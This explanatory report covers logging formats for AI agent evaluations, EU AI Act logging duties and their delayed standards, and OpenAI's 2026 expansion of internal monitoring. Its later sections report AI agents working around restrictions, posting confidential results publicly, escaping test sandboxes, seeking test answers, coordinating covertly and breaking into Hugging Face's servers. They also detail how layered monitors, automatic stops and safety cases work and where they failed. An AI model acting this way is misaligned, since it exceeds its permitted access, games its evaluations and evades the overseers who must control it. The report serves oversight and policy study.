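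Jacob Steinhardt works at Transluce, JJ Allaire at Meridian Labs and Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo, the organizations that make the three analysis tools. Their stake in the answer is a reason to be careful with the word "necessary" in the paper's title, though the individual errors the researchers found do not depend on that claim.

Kirgis and colleagues want compatible log formats, but not too soon. The history of OpenTelemetry's conventions supports their caution. If every evaluator had adopted the 2024 version, they would have built their tools around single-message events, which the project dropped a year later.

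Evaluation logs need to record more than an ordinary trace does. To decide whether an agent cheated, a reader has to know exactly what the agent was told, but OpenTelemetry's tools don't record this by default. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the rubric, the grader's decision and what the grader saw. OpenTelemetry has fields for the evaluation's name, score, label and explanation, but none for the rubric version. If an evaluator changes the rubric and the average score rises, those fields alone will not show whether the agent improved.

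### Which parts are ready

A log field seems ready to standardize if two tools logging the same event would record the same value, or values that software can convert between without judgement.

Identifiers and timestamps transfer easily between OpenInference and OpenTelemetry because OpenInference builds on OpenTelemetry's basic format. The sample records in Arize's *LLM Spans*, like OpenTelemetry's, have a trace identifier, a span identifier, a parent, and start and end times. The formats differ in the fields added to that base.

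Tool calls are nearly as good a candidate for standardising. The schemes use different names for the tool, the call identifier and the arguments, but the names mean the same things, and *Four schemas* finds that they are already converging. The agent's version also looks worth standardising now, because recording it would let the refund company calculate an error rate for each version.

Providers may store part of a prompt and charge less for reading it again, but they differ in whether they include this part in their token counts. OpenTelemetry says the total should include it, and had to write a separate guide for calculating the total for Anthropic's models. A standard for token counts therefore needs to define what the count includes, as well as name the field.

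How to log the content of conversations is less settled. OpenTelemetry changed its approach in 2025, the rival schemes still structure messages differently, and privacy rules limit what a company may keep. A common structure may soon be possible, but it would be much harder to agree on a common rule for whether to record the content.

OpenTelemetry's quality scores are not yet comparable across evaluators. Its notes give the example that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" from one evaluator and "not relevant" from another. If one grader marks the refund agent's politeness from 1 to 5 and another marks its compliance with policy as 0 or 1, a dashboard can average the two, but the average is meaningless. An optional label helps a person read each score, but each evaluator decides which labels to use.

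Risk labels are further from being standardised. In late November 2026, OpenTelemetry's list had no field for how risky an action was. That risk depends on who is using the agent, since a payment of 5,000 might be routine for an airline and alarming for a bookshop. Kirgis and colleagues similarly say that the organisations deploying agents know best which failures matter and how many they can accept. A law that requires logs, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, could reasonably specify the identifiers, times and tool calls while leaving the scores and labels open.

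A company can safely leave evaluation decisions open only if it keeps the messages and tool results for later grading. If it relied on OpenTelemetry's defaults, it may have a list of which tools ran and when, but no content for a new grader to read.

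## EU AI Act duties dated before their technical standards were ready

OpenTelemetry's contributors can keep revising their field names because no law sets a date for using them. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, required many AI systems to keep automatic logs from August 2026 and left the technical detail to standards committees. Six days before the requirement was due to start, an amendment postponed it. The committees were still collecting comments on their draft logging standard when the original date came.

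### Logs, storage and a monitoring plan

The duty applies to "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the uses that qualify, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift, can also qualify. The refund agent probably would not qualify, but software that ranks job applicants would. The Act calls the company that sells the ranking software its "provider" and an employer that uses it a "deployer".

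Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor how it runs. For the ranking software, useful entries might include a switch to a new model, a sudden fall in the share of women it shortlists, or a batch of CVs in a language nobody tested. Systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces against a watchlist, must specifically log the period of use, the database searched, the input data and the people who checked the result.

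Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, half as long as US federal agencies must now keep theirs.

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after the sale, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set one compulsory template for these plans. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Legislators wanted providers to be able to fit the plan to their own organisation. But a regulator comparing two ranking products may now find that one provider checks selection rates by sex every month while the other only counts complaints.

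The amendment postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It does not list Article 72 among the postponed provisions, but the monitoring duty in that article presumably will not apply until those rules do.

### The presumption of conformity

The Act does not specify which events a ranking system should log, or in how much detail. Companies expected to find that in a harmonised standard, a European specification that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC, two bodies made up of national standards organisations, write these standards. After they publish one, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law before listing it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

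Once a standard is on the list, regulators must presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission wrote in its request to the standards bodies that, for high-risk systems, these can include any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, one of which is logging. The presumption applies only to the requirements covered, so a company that follows a logging standard still has to show in some other way that its training data are good enough.

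Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company can read Article 12, decide what to log, and defend that choice to a regulator. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, argues that this is more complex and costs more than following a standard. Smith's clearest example is the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until harmonised standards arrived in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan to pay an outside body for an assessment that a standard would have let them do themselves.

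### Three years of drafting

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, fourteen months before the EU published the final Act. It was trying to follow the advice of those who defend early standards, but the standards bodies had to start from a law that legislators were still changing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due in April 2025 |
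| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| 28 May 2026 | The draft logging standard goes out for comment |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for listed uses such as recruitment |
| 20 August 2026 | Comments on the logging draft close |
| 30 May 2027 | Forecast publication of the logging standard |
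| 2 December 2027 | New start for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products |

The Commission revised its request for the standards in mid-2025. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. CEN and CENELEC had finished only one of the standards by the later date.

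Smith blames the delay on the number and difficulty of the standards, the limited resources of the organisations writing them, and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most varied committees in recent European standardisation. The Commission also requested standards on some subjects that had no established practice. ANEC (2025), a consumer body that takes part in the work, also blames "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and an inefficient management system. Such delays are not unusual, though, and Smith notes that the revision of Europe's cement standard has taken more than a decade.

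In autumn 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work. On 30 September their technical board postponed new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later the boards agreed on stronger measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional and temporary. They asked the committee to have a small group of its experts finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive each draft for information and final comments before it went to public consultation. If the consultation went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. They aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

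Skipping the vote saves time, but the first edition is then published with known complaints against it. A company that builds to that edition should expect to redo some of the work. The process has also drawn outside criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission about transparency on 27 November.

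So far the speed-up has produced one usable standard, EN 18286, on quality management. It still went through a formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission listed it (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Providers who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system (Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The other standards, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still under development in October.

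### What the logging draft contains

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* is the draft standard meant to support Article 12. CEN's catalogue listed 12 February 2025 as the due date for sending it out for comment, but it went out more than fifteen months later.

The draft defines an event as any change in the system's state or circumstances, including changes in the input, prediction accuracy or security. An expected change that fails to happen also counts. For example, if a recruiter is supposed to approve each shortlist and one goes out without approval, the missing approval is an event.

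Under the draft, a system is traceable if someone could reconstruct from its logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". A regulator or provider should be able to confirm that the system matched the version on sale and was doing the job its provider intended. The provider decides how much traceability its product needs based on the harm the product might cause. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than the Act's six months. For example, a rejected applicant may learn only a year later, from a news report, that the software marked down people from certain postcodes.

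OpenTelemetry specifies details such as what to call the field for a model's name, whereas the European draft requires each provider to determine which events matter for its own product and review the list over time. Two ranking products could both follow the draft and produce logs that no single dashboard can read.

A companion international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may close some of that gap because it includes a common model for the information in a log. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the Act, which makes the legal presumption possible. The international standard reached its final draft in spring 2026. But the European draft also depends on the quality-management standard and the unfinished risk-management standard, so companies can't fully apply the European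 standard until all of them are ready.

CEN forecasts publication of the logging standard on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard takes as long, companies could rely on it from about the start of September 2027, three months before the new start date. That margin is thin, given that the draft was already more than a year late when it went out for comment.

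An error in the finished standard would spread widely, because national standards organisations in 34 countries would have to adopt the text unchanged, and software suppliers in those countries would have a reason to build to it. This would help interoperability, but it would also make a bad retention rule or a badly chosen list of events hard to correct.

### Moving the dates

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. Duties for recruitment software and the other listed uses would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products would begin twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

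The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament's committees preferred to make those last two dates fixed, and the final amendment did so. It delayed the duties by sixteen months for the listed uses and by a year for AI in products, whose duties had been due in August 2027.

On the present forecast, choosing a fixed date over a floating one may have made no difference to the listed uses. If the Commission had waited for the logging standard and confirmed it in September 2027, the six months after that would have ended in March 2028, so the latest permitted date of 2 December 2027 would have applied anyway. But a fixed date is easier to plan for, and a floating one would have given companies on the standards committees a reason to prefer slow progress, at least until the cut-off.

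The fixed dates have the same weakness as the original one, because nothing delays the duties if the standards are late again. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, but they may be tempted to because of the one in July 2026.

### The arguments over delay

Legislators gave two reasons for the amendment: standards and other guidance were late, and so was the appointment of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the duties. They wrote that starting the duties on time risked a significant increase in costs. They also feared that countries would interpret the rules differently if companies had no common guidance.

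Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, sets out where the main interest groups stood while the amendment was under discussion:

| Organisation | Position on the high-risk timetable |
|---|---|
| CCIA Europe, a technology industry association | Delay necessary, with fixed dates |
| SME United, for small businesses | Start only once standards and official guidance exist |
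| Connect Europe and GSMA, for telecoms companies | Start a year after the standards are in place |
| BEUC, for consumers | Concerned about the delay |
| Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group | Regrets the delay |

Small firms were more divided than the table suggests. In the Commission's consultation, many asked for tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes in the law.

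The main argument for delay is that it avoids wasted spending. If the company with the ranking software hires consultants in early 2026 to design its logs, and the standard arrives in 2027 with a different list of events, it pays for the design twice. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did no separate impact assessment, on the ground that the changes were technical. The estimate does not cover any effects on applicants or borrowers during the extra sixteen months.

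ANEC had rejected the idea of a delay before the Commission published its proposal. It argued that standards are voluntary, so anyone can obey the law without them, and that companies are used to working under rules while standards develop. It also argued that the risks to consumers "exist today" and that delay would teach companies they could stall a law through its technical committees.

ANEC seems right about the law, and its argument is stronger for logging than for most of the other duties. The logging draft's first requirement, that systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life, is almost the same as Article 12. A company that had followed the Act alone and kept broad records would probably have needed to add some events and lengthen its storage period. Those changes are fairly easy to make later, but a company can't go back and record events it missed in 2026.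 The case for waiting is stronger for a duty such as managing risks to fundamental rights, where a company might have to redesign its whole procedure.

Legislators could have set one date for the logging rule for high-risk systems and another for the formal assessment of products for which the standards mattered most. They did something similar elsewhere in the Act. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system began on 2 August 2026 as planned, and only providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market got four more months to start marking the output as artificial. For high-risk systems, the amendment moved the logging rule along with all the other duties. Separate dates would have meant more rules to track, and national authorities might not have been ready to check the logs, but even unchecked logs would have been available to investigators later.

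### Systems already on the market

The delay lasts longer than sixteen months for some products. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system first sold or put into service before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment makes clear that this exemption covers a type and model of system, so one sale before that date also exempts later copies.

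If the ranking software goes on sale in October 2027 and one employer buys it, the provider can sell the same version to a thousand more employers in 2028 and 2029 without meeting the logging rule or assessing the product. This exemption has no end date for private customers. A competitor that launches a similar product in January 2028 has to meet the logging rule and assess its product.

Under the original timetable, this exemption would have covered only products launched before August 2026. The postponement extends it to products launched in the following sixteen months, including the newest agents. Some of these systems may never come under the rules, which is a stronger argument against the postponement than the sixteen-month wait.

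How many systems stay exempt depends on how often they change. Software that ranks applicants may get a new underlying model every few months, and its provider would find it hard to keep calling such changes insignificant. A system inside a machine might run unaltered for fifteen years. The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone, or to describe a large change as a small one. The provider is the first to judge whether a change is significant. To dispute that judgement, regulators would need records of earlier versions, which providers of exempt systems don't have to keep.

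The rule is stricter for high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must bring them into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A town that buys benefits software without logs in the autumn of 2027 will have under three years to add logging or replace the software, so it would do well to require logging in the contract.

### General-purpose models

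Developers of general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build products such as chatbots, did not get a postponement. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, before any harmonised standard existed. They must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year after these duties began.

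A code of practice, published the month before the duties for general-purpose AI models began, took the place of standards. Developers can use it to show that they comply. The European Parliament's researchers point out that it does not give developers the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does, so a developer that follows the code has a weaker legal defence than one that follows a standard. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models.

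The EU AI Act started one set of duties with an interim guide and delayed another set so that standards could be finished first.

The two sets of duties are only roughly comparable. The general-purpose model duties apply to a fairly small number of large developers and consist mostly of writing documents. The high-risk rules apply to many small companies and cover the design of the product itself. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, whereas the high-risk rules depend on national authorities that several countries had been slow to appoint.

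The year without fines is probably the easiest part to copy. Developers had to start keeping documentation in August 2025, and had twelve months to learn what the Commission expected before they could be fined. Under the same arrangement, high-risk logging would have started in August 2026, with penalties to follow once the standard existed. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, and these carry a presumption of conformity too. Legislators listed delays to both the standards and the common specifications among their reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

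## OpenAI's extension of monitoring to models already in internal use

In 2026, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its own models without a set timetable, mostly after something had gone wrong. Most of the evidence is the company's own account, though two outside groups examined parts of it.

### Coding agents, then a long-running model

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of the work its staff gave to coding agents. Its most powerful model at the time read each session, including the agent's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents working around restrictions to finish a task, but no sabotage.

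Staff also had limited access to a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models generally gave up when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. After being told to share some results only inside the company, it posted them on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and later used it.

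OpenAI paused access to the model and changed its tests and monitoring. The company's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time. Suppose a refund agent may pay up to 100 without approval, and it pays a customer 90 three times for the same complaint. Each payment is within the limit, so only a check on the whole sequence would show that the customer got 270. OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can pause a session until the user reviews it. The company also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks.

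Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the rest to be low in severity. It gave no figures, and a model does not always misbehave in the same way when a situation is replayed. Safeguards also tend to do better on the incidents that shaped them than on new ones. Limited access had resumed several weeks before the July post, and OpenAI had seen no serious evasion since.

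### The tests without monitors

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests, agents running an internal research model got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They shared information on an improvised message board, looked for answers to their tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

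Agents had first left each other messages in May, during training, and OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who ran the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
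| 4–5 July | An internal service failed under the agents' activity | The security team removed some access, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials, a week after the break-in | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI already had software that could have read these agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It had also left off some of the protections on its customers' models because it wanted to see what the models could do. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold.

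OpenAI has since run its newer monitors on a reconstruction of the incident. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the monitors sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first got out of their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody acted on the 27 June alert.

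OpenAI could reconstruct the incident because it had kept the agents' transcripts, whereas some federal agencies had no logs after the SolarWinds breach. But nobody was reading the transcripts in time, so better logging alone would not have been enough.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that there were so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also could not question the model involved or get direct access to data about the infrastructure.

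### The monitoring OpenAI added in August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" hacking abilities under its own risk rules. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

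OpenAI described a wider system on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

The monitoring begins with cheap checks and uses more computing power only where they find something:

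1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and flag worrying patterns.
2. Automated investigators examine what the classifiers flag. They look at the agent's tool calls, its reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

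OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying a concern. By late October it had divided the investigation into further steps, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. It was also forwarding a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers had not flagged, to catch what they missed.

A flag does not change the model's reward during training. If a model received less reward whenever its written reasoning admitted to misconduct, it might learn to leave out the admission and continue the misconduct, which would leave the monitors with less evidence.

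The August rules filled in much of what OpenAI had left uncovered:

| Use of the model | Before the July incident | From August |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's coding agents | Monitoring on most of it | Monitoring continued |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Monitoring on many of the most advanced runs | All runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evaluations with tools | Partial, and none on the tests in the incident | All evaluations for the same models |
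| Other research use with tools | Partial | All use of Astra |

The outside groups METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. They estimated that, for GPT-5.5 and stronger models, the monitors could have reached between 75% and 94% of what internal agents did, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. This is compatible with the 99.9% OpenAI gave in March, which covered only coding agents. But the testers also found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, as Diario TI reports. OpenAI could count a session as covered even if no person or software had read all of it.

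### An alert in September, and no automatic stop

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service, although it should have had no access to the live internet. OpenAI's monitors caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

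OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company as saying that its case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with no internet access (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

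During the pause, OpenAI also published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines recommend records that nobody can alter, live monitoring and automatic pausing. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to staff or customers using a finished model.

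On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the model can no longer produce output for that job. If Control Room fails, every job stops. Any research job that uses a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case.

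The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the shutdown order. In September, detection and starting the human review took 18 minutes, and most of the remaining two hours or so went to deciding what to do and shutting the run down by hand. Control Room speeds up the shutdown, but a hesitant reviewer could still take an hour to order it.

OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the shared software that runs its models because research jobs are scattered among teams and change often, while that software has fewer parts and changes less. Federal systems on Cloud.gov similarly inherit logging from the platform. Retrofitting a shared stop mechanism also takes less work than adding a separate one to every job.

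By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also set out a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

### The running cost and the cost of being late

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than training it. If the monitored jobs use 50 units of inference compute, monitoring uses another 10, which is about 3% of the total for a company that uses 300 units on everything it does.

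The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to monitoring is unknown because the company has not said how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

This is a running cost, so OpenAI would have paid it for longer if it had started earlier, just as a company that starts monitoring in August instead of March saves five months of it. Monitoring also takes staff time. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work are limited to office hours, and OpenAI had turned off paging for its staff's coding agents.

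Acting late was disruptive because OpenAI had to change research that was already under way. After the incident, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided job by job which could restart. As of 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to finish moving them to more secure environments. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures.

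Computing time allows a rough comparison between pausing and monitoring. If monitoring a job uses a fifth as much compute as the job itself, stopping the job for two weeks leaves as much compute idle as ten weeks of monitoring would use. The September pause lasted about 11 days, equivalent to about eight more weeks of monitoring. By this measure, a job that stopped for both pauses lost as much computing time as about 18 weeks of monitoring. The real loss would be smaller if OpenAI gave the idle machines other work, and larger if a late model lost it customers.

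Early monitoring would not have avoided all of this. OpenAI also used the August pause to strengthen the isolation of its research systems, and it would have had to respond to Astra's abilities whenever it discovered them. In September the isolation failed, although the monitoring worked. Secure environments cost money whenever a company builds them, but building them first avoids having to stop and move hundreds of running jobs.

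In the earlier cost model, moving the jobs is part of the cost of late integration, and the harm to others is separate. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times. There is no public estimate of what that activity cost them.

### Could tests have caught it first?

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, because tests can't cover every situation and their conditions never quite match those of real work. So the company wants limited use under close monitoring, with the ability to pause or roll back. It can turn each failure into a new test and widen access once the model passes. Sheahan (2026) made a similar argument for OpenAI in January in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writing that some "unknown unknowns" appear only when the full range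 of users gets a model.

The argument is strong for rare failures. If a model does something harmful in one task in 10,000, a suite of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of showing it. Staff who gave the model 50,000 tasks would see it about five times. Clotting from the Janssen vaccine was also too rare for trials to measure the risk.

Some of the long-running model's failures were of a different kind. OpenAI concluded that its tests should match the length of real tasks, and longer tests might have revealed some of the failures before any staff member had access. OpenAI needed real use to learn this, but other developers can now learn it from OpenAI's post.

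A second weakness of tests is that a model may recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, surprisingly, models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, but its failure rate was not a good estimate of the failure rate in real use.

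Monitoring real use also has limits, because monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures can take a long time to appear, and OpenAI's researchers do not use models the way its customers do.

Critics of the July account accepted that a developer can learn from a model's use but doubted that OpenAI was learning the right lesson. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed the pause but warned that a developer who patches each failure as it appears, without finding the underlying problem, is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's later investigation lends this some support, since it found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded agents for probing their environment in unintended ways. This may have made them more likely to do it again in the tests. Better monitoring would not change those rewards, but OpenAI says it has also been changing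 how it trains models, rewarding them for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

Another reply is that OpenAI's argument about tests, even if fully accepted, implies that monitoring should have been complete before use began, because evaluators learn from limited use only if somebody is watching. OpenAI learned quickly from the long-running model because it was monitoring that model, and slowly from the Hugging Face agents because it was not monitoring those tests. The company has conceded part of this, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

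The strongest evidence for the reply is that OpenAI already had the means to monitor those tests. In March it was already reading the reasoning of its coding agents. It had ranked its work by risk, as Srikumar and Nguyen advise, and put staff use and the most advanced training runs at the top. The tests that led to the break-in fell outside the monitored group. A fifth more compute on those tests would probably have been a small expense compared with what followed.

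What counts as complete monitoring changes over time. Before staff used the long-running model, OpenAI's controls mainly checked single actions. The company seems to have learned from that use how much a whole sequence of actions can matter. In September, with the wider monitoring in place, the weak points were the internet restrictions and the automatic stop. OpenAI could have monitored every tool-using job from the start, but it could not have known in advance every way an agent might misbehave.

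The break-in also complicates the usual advice to test first and deploy afterwards, because the agents did the damage during a test. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. For agents with tools, monitoring has to be in place before evaluation as well as before use.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, described earlier, was in place before staff used the model widely, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards.

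In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first assessment in which an outsider had employee-like access to a frontier developer's internal systems. Anthropic had been relying on its monitors before any outsider tested them in this way, and OpenAI was doing the same until late July.

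According to The Next Web, OpenAI paused training in August, while Anthropic argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report. METR published outside reviews of two sections of that report, on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic's argument depends on its safeguards working, so outside tests of its monitors are more useful evidence than the report's length.

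Google took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a METR pilot on the risks of agents that AI developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the month to 16 March. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", which sets no order between monitoring and internal use. Neither the pilot nor that wording shows whether Google's monitors were running before its staff began using a new model, so the comparison with OpenAI is limited.

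The heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the promised access.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously,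 with a detailed public report at least every quarter.
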